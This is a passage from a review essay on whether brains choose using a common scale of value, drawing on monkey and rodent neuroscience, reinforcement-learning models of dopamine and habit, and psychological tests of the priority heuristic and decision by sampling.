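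The light did have an effect in another task, where four of the same rats had to press a lever more and more times for each reward. They gave up sooner when the light was on. In an earlier study, the same laboratory had silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, again without affecting choices between pellets. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits can support such choices in parallel, and that the orbitofrontal cortex may matter more when a choice is new or changing quickly, whereas their rats had practised for months.

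By contrast, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that silencing a lateral orbital area badly disrupted choices between juices. The mice fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side. This shows that they needed the region to choose well, but not what the region contributed, because losing any necessary information could have had the same effect.

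### Adding a little value

Adding neural activity allows a more specific test. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed weak electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. Cells for the two juices are mixed together there, so the current should excite both kinds, and we might expect the effects to cancel out.

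But they shouldn't cancel out if the cells adjust to the range of values. Suppose the offers of A range in value from 0 to 10 and those of B from 0 to 5, and the firing rate of the cells for each juice rises by 20 spikes a second across its range. One extra spike a second then adds 0.5 to the value of A but only 0.25 to the value of B. The current should therefore push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range.

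Over 96 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, the change in the monkeys' exchange rate correlated with the difference between the ranges, as predicted (with a correlation of at least 0.34). In 33 cases, the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts on offer. The effect of the current usually changed in the predicted direction. This is strong evidence, because a current that merely confused or distracted the monkeys wouldn't favour the juice with the wider range.

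Stronger currents made choices more erratic, but they might also have disrupted nearby regions. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa therefore used only 5 to 15 microamps in a second study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022). This current made choices more erratic when applied during the second offer but not the first, and it didn't change the exchange rate. The monkeys could compare the juices only once they had seen the second offer, so the researchers concluded that the region helps with the comparison.

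These results don't contradict those from rats, because changing a region's activity may affect a choice even if the animal could have chosen without that region. Together, the results suggest that monkeys use a graded signal in the orbitofrontal cortex when they choose between juices, but not that every choice depends on that signal. Since both options were juices, the monkey results also don't show that the brain values food, safety and company on the same scale.

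### Totals or attributes

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, looked for a neural signal of the total value of options with two attributes. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of getting them, each shown by a separate bar on the screen. Of the 322 orbitofrontal cells recorded, about 10 per cent at any moment combined the sweetness and probability of the chosen drink, while between 20 and 30 per cent followed only one attribute.

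When a monkey looked at a bar, many cells responded only to the attribute it showed, either sweetness or probability, and responded less if the other drink was better on that attribute. The monkeys' mistakes also suggested that they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Taller meant better for some bars and worse for others. The monkeys chose less accurately when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and so did the two probability bars. Different rules for sweetness and probability within one drink made no difference, although they should have made it harder to calculate a total. Expected utility theory requires multiplying sweetness by probability, but a model that adds them fitted the monkeys' choices better.

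Another part of the brain may still combine the attributes. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines the lateral habenula, a much older structure. Monkeys chose between gambles for juice, and some gambles revealed the result early. The monkeys couldn't use this information, but like the starlings that lost food to learn the outcome sooner, they were willing to give up some juice for it. One monkey gave up 0.048 ml on average, about 16 per cent of the usual reward.

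Many habenula cells combined the juice and the news into a single value, firing less for better offers. Their activity predicted the monkey's choice, and a weak current during an offer made the monkey less likely to choose it, as if the offer had lost some of its value. Cells in an area that sends signals to the habenula combined the two only partly. Juice and news are much less alike than two juices, so I find this the most impressive evidence so far for a common currency.

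Some researchers have tested directly whether cells' responses satisfy the axioms. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found gambles between which two monkeys were indifferent, and showed that cells in the amygdala responded about equally to them. This is further evidence that cells combine the size and the chance of a reward. It is weaker evidence about whether the monkeys are rational, because a finite number of choices can hardly violate continuity.

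### Could the claim still turn out to be false?

Critics have often argued that decoy effects and preference reversals refute a common currency, because a single scale should fix how much of one attribute makes up for another. Sripada replies that only the economists' kind of utility requires consistent preferences. A mechanism in the brain must estimate each option's value using attention, memory and noisy comparisons, all of which can change with context.

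This seems right, but then defenders of the common currency can't use consistent choices as evidence either, because the worms chose consistently without any value signal that researchers could find. Their case has to rest on evidence from inside the brain.

Sripada says that a common currency must represent how much better one option is than another. The claim that the brain uses one would therefore be false of any choice that people make by only ranking the options, or by following a fixed rule that links a situation to an action. He also accepts that people who use simple shortcuts don't choose directly by value.

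But he extends the claim in two ways that make it harder to refute. First, he includes animals that use rewards only while learning which actions to take, even if they don't compare values when they act. Second, he argues that when two systems disagree, the brain may use value to decide which to trust. For example, a planning system might give A a value of 12 and B a value of 4, while a habit system simply selects B. The two outputs aren't on the same scale, but the brain could compare how useful each system has been and how much effort it takes.

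Wouter Kool and colleagues tested this second idea. They found that people planned more when accurate choices paid more, but only in a task where planning made them more accurate. If people simply planned whenever the stakes were high, they would also have planned more where planning didn't help. But the experiment tests an account of how people decide whether to plan, and a person could make that decision by value without comparing apples and oranges on a common scale.

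Perkins and Rich's results count against the idea that the orbitofrontal cortex compares totals, but they fit Sripada's model of the choice between job candidates, in which attention moves from one attribute to another. The model still needs a running total for each option, but this could be kept outside the orbitofrontal cortex. Sripada says that the common currency view would be false if evidence overturned all or most of the particular mechanisms he proposes, so a single experiment that refutes one mechanism hardly refutes the general view.

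Any common scale, wherever it is in the brain, must give equal values to things the animal values equally, and it would help to test this. The monkey that would give up 0.048 ml of juice for early news values the two equally. If the current in the habenula subtracts value, a pulse just strong enough to cancel 0.048 ml of extra juice should also just cancel the appeal of the news. If cancelling one took a much stronger pulse than cancelling the other, the habenula would not be using a single scale for both.

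## Can animals learn to choose without learning values?

An animal that learns from its rewards need not store how much each option is worth. It might learn only what to do. Hayden and Niv offer this as their main alternative to a common currency, and in 2021 Niv, Daniel Bennett and Angela Langdon proposed it as a minimal model of how animals learn from the results of their actions.

### Two ways to learn from a pellet

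Suppose that a rat can press lever A or lever B, and each press produces either one food pellet or nothing. A value learner keeps an estimate $V$ of what each lever pays. After pressing a lever and receiving a reward $r$, it moves that lever's estimate part of the way towards $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the estimate for A is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a pellet raises the estimate to $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. After many presses, the estimate stays close to the lever's average reward, and the rat chooses by comparing the two estimates.

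A policy learner keeps a tendency $h$ for each lever instead. It presses A with probability

$$\pi_A = \frac{e^{h_A}}{e^{h_A} + e^{h_B}}$$

and after pressing A it changes both tendencies:

$$h_A \leftarrow h_A + \alpha\,(r-b)(1-\pi_A), \qquad h_B \leftarrow h_B - \alpha\,(r-b)\,\pi_B$$

The baseline $b$ is usually the average of recent rewards. If the rat is equally likely to press either lever, the baseline is 0.5 and the learning rate is again 0.1, then a pellet from lever A raises the tendency to press A by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ and lowers the tendency to press B by the same amount. The rat will now press A about 51.2 per cent of the time. If pressing A had produced no pellet, the effect would have been the opposite. This is called a policy-gradient method because, on average, each change moves the tendencies in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

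With enough practice, both learners will usually press the better lever. To see how differently they get there, let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the average payouts and average over the two presses the rat might make. The expected change in $h_A$ is

$$\alpha\,\pi_A\pi_B\,(q_A - q_B)$$

The baseline cancels out, so the average effect depends only on the difference between the levers' reward rates. Levers that give a reward 80 and 60 per cent of the time have the same average effect as levers that do so 40 and 20 per cent of the time. When the rat is equally likely to press either lever, each press raises its tendency to press the better one by 0.005 on average. As long as A has the higher reward rate, this tendency keeps growing on average and never settles at a fixed value, so the rat presses A more and more consistently even if the difference is small.

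This is why we can't treat the learned tendencies as values. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A value learner that tries them all often enough ends up with estimates close to these numbers. A policy learner may settle on the third action alone, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth action is as good as the third but has the same weight as the first, which is the worst.

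### A less punishing option

An experimenter can exploit this difference by training an animal on both pairs of levers and then offering it one lever from each. For example, the choice could be between the worse lever from the rich pair, which gives a reward 60 per cent of the time, and the better lever from the poor pair, which gives one 40 per cent of the time. A value learner should take the first lever, but a policy learner that carries its tendencies over should take the second, because it has learned to avoid the first and press the second.

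Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) did something similar with people in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*. According to Hayden and Niv, people learned which of two options brought a reward more often, and which of two others brought a punishment less often. They also saw what the option they turned down would have given them. Later, given a choice between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second, they tended to take the less punishing one. That was a bad choice, because it sometimes brought a punishment, while the other option sometimes brought a reward.

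Hayden and Niv conclude that value learning can't explain this, but their conclusion holds only if people learn values on a fixed scale. *The Computational Development of Reinforcement Learning during Adolescence* describes another possibility, in which people judge each outcome against the average value of the pair it came from. Suppose the rewarding options win a point 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and the punishing options lose a point 25 and 75 per cent of the time. The average is 0.5 in the rewarding pair and −0.5 in the punishing pair. The less rewarding option, worth 0.25, is 0.25 below its pair's average, while the less punishing option, worth −0.25, is 0.25 above its own. Someone who stored these relative values would prefer the less punishing option too. Palminteri and colleagues themselves use the term "value signals" in their title.

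The same difficulty arises with a 2011 experiment by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw. People chose between two options that paid with different probabilities and then saw what both would have paid. Trials on which both options pay are the most informative, because a value learner should raise both estimates, while someone who learns only which option to favour has no reason to change anything. Hayden and Niv report that people's choices, and the prediction errors measured in their basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions. This is good evidence against separate values for the two options. But *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* found that activity in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, rose with the difference between the chosen and the unchosen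 outcome and fell with the difference the person had expected, which is the pattern a brain that learned relative values would produce.

Longer training might help separate the two explanations. A relative value stops changing once it is accurate, but a policy learner's tendency to choose the better option keeps growing as long as that option gives more reward. People who had learned relative values could still become more consistent if they gradually stopped exploring, so an experimenter would have to rule that out.

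### Rewards that come later

Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that expected reward and value are the same thing in tasks where levers deliver rewards immediately. They argue that this is why a policy learner in such tasks misleadingly seems to need only the reward it has just received. Many experiments on choice use these tasks, so the difference between expected reward and value is easy to miss.

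It appears as soon as actions have later consequences. Recall the agent that could take a reward of 1 now or wait a step for 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting brings no reward at first, so an agent that reinforced actions by their immediate rewards would learn to take the 1. A standard policy-gradient method called REINFORCE uses the whole discounted sum of rewards that followed each action:

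$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the tendencies, and the gradient shows how to change them to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The rule for the levers is a special case with a baseline subtracted from the reward. In the example, waiting is worth 1.8 and choosing at random is worth 1.4. An agent that starts by choosing at random therefore becomes more likely to wait, because waiting is worth 0.4 more than its average.

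Fox and Loewenstein point out that $R_t$ is an estimate of the action's value. A policy learner uses this estimate once to change its policy, then discards it. It also has to remember everything it did until the episode ends, whereas a value learner can update its estimates at every step. A policy learner may therefore look simpler to a statistician, who counts the parameters fitted to the data, but need more memory.

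The actor-critic method avoids the wait by splitting the work. The critic learns the value of each state, averaged over the actions the agent might take there. The actor learns the tendencies. After each step, the critic calculates a prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the old state and $s'$ the new one. Suppose the critic has learned that the starting state is worth 1.4 and the waiting state 2. If the agent waits, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 2 - 1.4 = 0.4$, and the actor can raise the tendency to wait before the reward arrives. If the agent takes the 1, the error is $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, and the actor lowers the tendency to take it. As Hayden and Niv stress, neither part stores the values of the individual actions. The critic knows how good the situation is, and the actor knows what to do in it.

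### Dopamine and prediction errors

Some neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine behave as if they carried the critic's prediction error. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) traces this finding to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, who compared the activity of these neurons with the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. Early in training, the neurons respond to a reward such as juice. Later they respond to the cue that predicts it. This shift follows from the formula for the error. If an unexpected cue predicts juice worth 1, and the juice follows so soon that we can ignore discounting, the error is 1 when the cue appears and $1 - 1 = 0$ when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

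Researchers often cite this reward prediction error as evidence that the brain learns the values of actions. But an actor-critic needs the same error to train its actor, so the signal alone doesn't show whether the animal stores action values. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024), Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues trained mice to lick one of two spouts depending on a sound. When the researchers reversed the rule, many mice went back to licking mainly their favourite spout. In these sessions, dopamine in the ventral striatum rose more after the sound when the mouse went on to choose correctly, which happened mostly when the sound called for its favourite spout. A critic would produce this pattern, because the value of hearing a sound depends on what the mouse will do next, but a store of action values could produce it too.

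One direct comparison favours policy learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* fitted two models to the behaviour of nine mice learning that a cue predicted a reward after a short delay. One model learned values, and the other learned a policy using a version of REINFORCE. Both had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the policy learner fitted significantly better. However, the sample was small, and learning to prepare for a single reward is quite different from comparing two goods, such as apples and oranges.

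### Learning by repetition

Policy learners and actor-critics both need rewards to learn. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits need not involve values at all, because animals also tend to repeat whatever they have done before. We can write a simple version of this idea almost exactly like the value learner's rule:

$$c \leftarrow c + \alpha\,(a - c)$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the link between a situation and an action, and $a$ is 1 if the animal takes the action and 0 otherwise. If a mouse turns left after hearing a tone, a strength of 0.5 rises to 0.55, whether or not the mouse finds water there. The difference $a - c$, an action prediction error, measures how surprising the action was. It shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45 and then 0.405 as the mouse repeats the turn.

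Repetition could explain why habits often persist after their reward has lost its appeal. But persistence alone doesn't show that an animal has no values, because an animal that had stored a high value for a lever would also keep pressing it until it experienced the change in the reward.

### Low tones and high tones

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this second kind of error in mice. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a rapid jumble of tones. To get its reward, it then had to go to the left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were low (5–10 kHz) or high (20–40 kHz).

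The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, the region at its rear. When they temporarily silenced it, trained mice did much worse, though silencing the dorsomedial striatum had no such effect. Mice that lost this region before training learned more slowly and never became as good as the others. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that connect to it had a similar effect, but didn't make the mice slower to reach the ports. When the researchers used a drug to block a type of receptor involved in learning, mice still in training did worse, but expert mice were unaffected.

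A fluorescent sensor showed when dopamine was released. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose after rewards and dipped when an expected reward failed to come. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to rewards. This movement signal was the same on trials when the researchers left out the sound.

A signal that follows movement might simply be part of moving. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore tested several predictions that are specific to an action prediction error:

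- The signal should shrink as the mouse learns which way it will go after each sound. It did, and changes in the mouse's speed and turning angle didn't account for this.
- It should be smaller when the mouse has just made the same choice after the same sound, which it was.
- It should grow if the mouse makes a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound. When the researchers replaced one of the sounds with white noise, the signal grew, while the ventral striatum's response to the cue became smaller.
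- It should ignore value. Unexpectedly large or small rewards changed dopamine in the ventral striatum but made no significant difference in the tail.

The last result needs some caution because the researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings responded to reward. They did so because earlier work had found no such responses in the tail, and they examined the brains of six of the mice to confirm that the probes had missed the tail. Excluding recordings because they respond to reward makes it easier to conclude that a region does not respond to reward, so it matters a good deal whether those probes were outside the tail.

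The experiments that added dopamine don't depend on this conclusion. Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice made their choices, on trials when the sound favoured the opposite side. The light didn't change choices on the stimulated trials, but a bias towards that opposite side built up gradually over a session, as it would if the mice were learning. Releasing dopamine when the outcome arrived had no effect. The mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation, so they didn't seem to enjoy it. When they could choose freely between ports, stimulating the ventral striatum made them favour the port where they received it, but stimulating the tail didn't.

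Natural variations in dopamine fitted the same explanation. After a larger dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its path was more similar to the previous one.

### A habit needs a teacher

If dopamine in the tail of the striatum strengthens whatever the mouse does, the mouse can't learn from that signal alone which port is correct. Greenstreet and colleagues showed this by simulating three learners. The first learned only by repetition and never mastered the task, because it began by going left and right equally often after each sound and repetition preserved that. The second, an actor-critic trained by reward prediction errors, did learn the task. The third combined both systems. It did no better than the actor-critic alone at first, but once its actor-critic had begun to favour the correct ports, repetition strengthened those choices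 and it improved faster.

The mice followed a similar course. Silencing either of the tail's two types of output neuron had no significant effect early in training. It had a consistent effect only once mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time, and the effect grew as they became experts. To reproduce this transfer of control, the researchers had to assume that the actor's tendencies fade when rewards stop being surprising. They cite evidence for this fading, but the transfer could happen in other ways.

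It is also unclear whether the tail has only one dopamine signal. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud noises, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw these responses in the same mice. They suggest that different groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

Still, a trained mouse seems to choose partly by using links that rewards never directly strengthened. It resembles the agent with the single rule "wait", but it had to learn its rule. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that the links can be thought of as storing long-term value, because the mouse first repeated those actions to get rewards. But under the repetition rule above, a link's strength depends only on how consistently the mouse acts. If one sound led to two drops of water and another to one, and the mouse always went to the correct port, both links would end up equally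 strong.

### A tone that predicts a tone

Dopamine also responds to surprises that involve neither rewards nor the animal's own actions. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) exposed 14 rats to pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before B, and C before D, and the rats got no food. At first all four cues produced similar peaks of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The peaks shrank as the cues became familiar, but those for B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further. The dorsomedial striatum showed the same pattern, but weaker.

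To test whether B and D were just less interesting, the researchers trained five more rats and then reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D recovered immediately. In a third group of six rats, they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses also returned, which suggests that the rats had learned which cue followed which, not just that a second cue was coming.

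The main group of rats then learned that B, but not D, led to food. When they next heard A, which had never come with food, they searched for food more than when they heard C. They could do this only by combining what they had learned about A and B with what they had learned about B and food, and this inference depended on the orbitofrontal cortex. So the rats had learned something useful before there was any reward, and their dopamine had tracked their mistakes as they learned it.

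This finding doesn't support policy learning, since the rats had no actions to learn during the first stage, and dopamine behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error once food was involved. But the finding does weaken the argument that dopamine responses are evidence of value learning, because a dopamine response to a surprise isn't enough to show that the surprise was about reward.

### Value while learning and value while choosing

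Sripada replies that a policy learner still has a common currency, because it uses value to learn which actions to favour, even if it doesn't consult any values when it chooses.

One of his arguments is that a fully trained policy contains information about value, because it shows which actions have the highest expected value. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the policy is to play each a third of the time. This argument is weak by his own standard, because the weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four juice options don't show how much better one option is than another.

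His other argument is much stronger. To decide whether an episode went better than average, a policy learner has to combine everything that happened into one total, even if it found food in one episode and safety in another. The size of the total matters too. Suppose option A always gives 1 pellet, while option B gives 20 pellets a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. With a baseline of 0.9, a learner that noticed only whether each reward was above or below the baseline would strengthen A every time and weaken B nine times out of ten, so it would learn to prefer A. A learner that used the size of the difference would, on average, learn to prefer B.

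Fox and Loewenstein agree that policy learners still rely on value, and Hayden and Niv accept that adding up different rewards requires some common scale. But Hayden and Niv deny that animals routinely consult such a scale when they choose, and Sripada concedes in reply that animals may not. If an animal uses value only while learning, there is no reason to expect its brain to represent the values of apples and oranges while it decides between them. Many neuroscientists have been looking for such representations.

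Learning by repetition is a harder case for him, because an action prediction error doesn't include reward, even during learning. Sripada lists habits of this kind among the ways of choosing that don't use a common currency. The results in mice suggest a compromise, in which value guides early choices and repetition then preserves them.

Sripada also says that recent work shows value-free approaches struggling to explain important findings. He cites *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023), but this viewpoint article criticises a different theory, the free energy principle, according to which brains act to reduce prediction error and uncertainty. It objects especially to explaining preferences that way. For example, doctors accept many false alarms from a cancer test to avoid missing a tumour, although most patients don't have one. Hemmatian and colleagues argue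 that we can explain this only by how bad a missed tumour would be, not by what the doctors expect to find. This may be a good objection to the free energy principle, but it doesn't apply to a policy learner, which has rewards and can learn from a rare disaster.

Sripada's claim that all reinforcement learning algorithms use a common currency is close to true by definition, because researchers designed these algorithms to maximise a sum of rewards. Fox and Loewenstein similarly say that value comes from the goal that modellers assume, not from the method they choose for reaching it. Modellers who use the usual goal also assume, among other things, that the animal discounts the future at a constant rate and is indifferent to risk. Policy-gradient methods can work without some of these assumptions if the learner can score a whole episode, even if that score isn't a sum of separate rewards.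 So a brain that learned this way might need a score for each episode but not a value for each state or action.

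## Do models without a value function predict choices better?

A theory of learning doesn't explain how someone chooses between two gambles she has just read about. For such choices, Hayden and Niv point to psychological models in which people never work out what a gamble is worth. Two of these models, the priority heuristic and decision by sampling, make predictions precise enough to test. Both had early successes but have done badly in stricter tests. However, the models that now predict best don't give each option a fixed value of its own either.

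### One reason at a time

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people compare gambles on one feature at a time and stop as soon as they find a big enough difference. If each gamble has two outcomes and neither can lose money, the steps are:

1. Compare the lowest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble whose lowest prize is higher.
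2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the lowest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the largest prize.

In this model, people round a tenth of the largest prize to a convenient number, so if the largest prize is \$190, the lowest prizes must differ by at least \$20, not \$19.

These steps produce the Allais pattern. In the first problem, one option is \$1 million for certain, and the other is a gamble that could pay \$5 million or nothing. The lowest prizes, \$1 million and nothing, differ by more than a tenth of \$5 million, so the heuristic predicts that people will take the certain million. In the second problem, both gambles can pay nothing, with chances of 89 and 90 per cent. That difference is too small to count, so the heuristic predicts that people will take the gamble that could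 pay \$5 million. Most people make both choices, which expected utility theory can't explain. The heuristic also predicts each choice separately, whereas expected utility theory can't predict either without some information about the person's utilities.

The heuristic can also produce circular choices. In 1969 Amos Tversky used five gambles, running from a 29 per cent chance of \$5 to a 46 per cent chance of \$4. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 4 or 5 points. Between neighbours, the chances are too similar to matter, so people should choose the larger prize. But the chances in the first and last gambles differ by 17 points, so people should prefer the \$4 gamble to the \$5 one. Tversky's participants chose the larger prize between 65 and 75 per cent of the time when comparing neighbours, but chose the \$4 gamble over the \$5 one 63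 per cent of the time. No model with one fixed value for each gamble can reproduce this. However, Tversky had selected participants who already showed signs of such cycles in a preliminary session.

Brandstätter and colleagues then tried to predict what most people had chosen in 260 problems from earlier research. They compared the heuristic with three more complicated models, including cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory. They estimated these models' parameters from one set of problems and used them to predict choices in another. The heuristic got 87 per cent right, cumulative prospect theory 77 per cent, and the other two models 79 and 69 per cent. Testing a model on the same problems used to fit it can exaggerate how well it predicts. In a set of 100 randomly drawn pairs of gambles, cumulative prospect theory got 99 per cent right with parameters fitted to those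 pairs, but averaged only 82 per cent with parameters estimated from other problems.

The researchers also timed 121 students. The typical choice between two-outcome gambles took 9.3 seconds when the heuristic needed one step and 10.1 seconds when it needed three. The difference fits the heuristic, but it would also fit any model in which closer choices take longer.

Most of the 260 problems offered two gambles with similar average payouts. When the averages differ a lot, the heuristic can predict choices badly. For example, one problem offered a 74 per cent chance of 88 points or an 86 per cent chance of 19 points. The chance of getting nothing was 26 per cent for the first gamble and 14 per cent for the second, so the heuristic favours the second. Most people took the first, which is worth four times as much on average. In a further 450 problems, the heuristic beat its rivals when the averages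 were close, but did only slightly better than guessing in the quarter of problems where they differed most. In that quarter, assuming that people pick the gamble with the higher average predicted choices about as well as any of the complicated models.

Brandstätter and colleagues accept that the heuristic describes only difficult choices, so a person has to recognise that a choice is difficult before using it. She might do this by roughly estimating each gamble's average payoff, which would reintroduce a value calculation, or by checking whether either gamble has a very large advantage on some feature.

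### When two changes add up

None of the 260 problems had been designed to test the priority heuristic. *Dimension integration* (Birnbaum and LaCroix, 2008) designed a test for the whole family of models in which people base each choice on a single feature. It asked 260 people to choose between \$50 for certain and each of four gambles. The last column of the table gives the values from a rival model, explained below.

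| Even chance of | People who took the \$50 | Value in the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| \$60 or \$0 | 88% | \$20 |
| \$60 or \$30 | 72% | \$40 |
| \$95 or \$0 | 72% | \$32 |
| \$95 or \$30 | 27% | \$52 |

The priority heuristic predicts that most people will take the \$50 every time, because the gamble's lowest prize is always at least \$20 less than that, but most people took the last gamble.

The results also can't be explained by supposing that each person decides on one feature, but that people differ in which feature they look at first and how large a difference they require. Raising the lowest prize from nothing to \$30 changed the choices of 16 per cent of people, and raising the highest prize from \$60 to \$95 also changed the choices of 16 per cent. If everyone decided on one feature, making both changes could win over only people whom one of the changes would have won over alone.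 The share taking the \$50 should then have fallen from 88 to $88 - 16 - 16 = 56$ per cent, but it fell to 27. Birnbaum and LaCroix also repeated the questions to estimate how often people answered carelessly. Correcting for this makes the discrepancy larger. By their estimates, 70 per cent should truly have preferred the \$50 to the last gamble, but only 17 per cent did.

The rival model, which Michael Birnbaum had developed earlier, gives each gamble a value. In the model, attention shifts towards the worse outcomes, so the lower prize in an even gamble counts twice as much as the higher one. A gamble between \$95 and \$30 is worth $(95 + 2\times 30)/3 \approx 52$ dollars. It is the only gamble worth more than \$50 under the model, and the only one that most people took. Birnbaum had set the weights using earlier experiments, not these choices.

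Four further studies in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) led to the same conclusion. Few people's choices fitted any model that used one feature at a time, and very few people showed the cycles that the priority heuristic predicts. This is strong evidence that people combine chances and prizes when they compare simple gambles, though it doesn't show that they do so by multiplying and adding.

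It also does not show that a gamble has a fixed value. In a problem that Brandstätter and colleagues take from Birnbaum's earlier work, people choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. Urn A has 85 marbles worth \$100, 10 worth \$50 and 5 of another colour also worth \$50. Urn B has 85 marbles worth \$100, 10 of another colour also worth \$100, and 5 worth \$7. Here 63 per cent chose B. When the experimenters used one colour for each prize, so that A had 15 marbles worth \$50 and B had 95 worth \$100, only 20 per cent of the same people chose B, although the chances and prizes were identical. Birnbaum's model explains the reversal because it gives weight to each colour listed, but this means that the value it assigns to a gamble depends on how the gamble is described. The priority heuristic does not predict the reversal, since it favours A both times.

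### A curve made of ranks

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling in 2006. In their model, a person judges an amount of money by comparing it with a few amounts that come to mind and counting how many are smaller. *Decision by Sampling* (Stewart, 2009) gives the example of someone who wins £12 and thinks of £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82. Two of the five are smaller than £12, so its subjective value is 2/5. She only has to notice which of two amounts is larger, so the model doesn't assume she has a utility function for money.

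Ranks like these can nevertheless produce a curve that looks just like a utility curve. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* gives the example of someone whose memory holds £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. This person values an amount only by counting how many of the remembered amounts are smaller. The count is two for £20, four for £100 and six for £500, so going from £20 to £100 adds as much subjective value as going from £100 to £500. Both steps multiply the amount by five, so they would also add equal value under Bernoulli's logarithm.

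The shape of the curve depends on which amounts she remembers. £200 is larger than five of the seven amounts in that memory, or 71 per cent. If she remembered £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500 instead, £200 would be larger than only two of the six, or 33 per cent, and the curve would be close to a straight line.

To find out what amounts people might remember, Stewart and his colleagues looked at about 320,000 payments into accounts at a large British bank. Small payments were much more common than large ones, so as the amount increased, its rank among the payments rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The rank was roughly proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.47, which is close to Cramer's square root and to earlier estimates of 0.43 to 0.54 from experiments on how people value money. There were also more small payments out of the accounts than into them. A small loss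 would therefore exceed more remembered amounts than a gain of the same size, which would make the loss seem larger.

This explanation is attractive because the curve comes from data unrelated to choices among gambles. But payments into thousands of accounts are only a rough guide to one person's memory, and many economic quantities are distributed similarly. A better test is to change what people have recently seen and see whether their choices change.

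### Sixty practice choices

*How Incidental Values From the Environment Affect Decisions About Money, Risk, and Delay* (Ungemach et al., 2011) reported effects of this kind. In one study, people saw some prices before choosing between a 55 per cent chance of £0.50 and a 15 per cent chance of £1.50. One group saw £0.74 and £1.07. The larger prize was above both prices and the smaller was below both, so the larger should have seemed more attractive. The other group saw £0.19 and £3.80. Both prizes fell between these prices, so neither should have gained an advantage. The groups' choices differed as predicted. However, £1.50 was also above the first group's whole price range and only a little more than a third of the way up the second group's, so its position in the range, rather than its rank, could have produced the effect.

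*On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions* (Stewart, Reimers and Harris, 2015) reported changing the shape of people's utility functions. The same research group later found that it couldn't reliably recover the parameters describing those shapes, and withdrew the conclusion.

Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025) tried to avoid these problems in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*. They gave 728 people 60 practice choices with either mostly small or mostly large amounts, using the same range for both groups. Everyone then faced the same six test choices. According to the model, people who had seen mostly small amounts should have found the larger prizes more impressive and taken more risks. They chose the riskier option 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 44.2 per cent for those who had seen mostly large amounts. The results were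 about 12 times more likely if the practice had no effect than if it did.

This is good evidence against the idea that recent amounts reset the value of money in simple choices. People might still compare an amount with memories built up over years, which an hour in a laboratory would barely change, but that would make the model much harder to test. The range of recent amounts may matter even if their ranks don't. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains and Losses Experienced* defends an effect of this kind.

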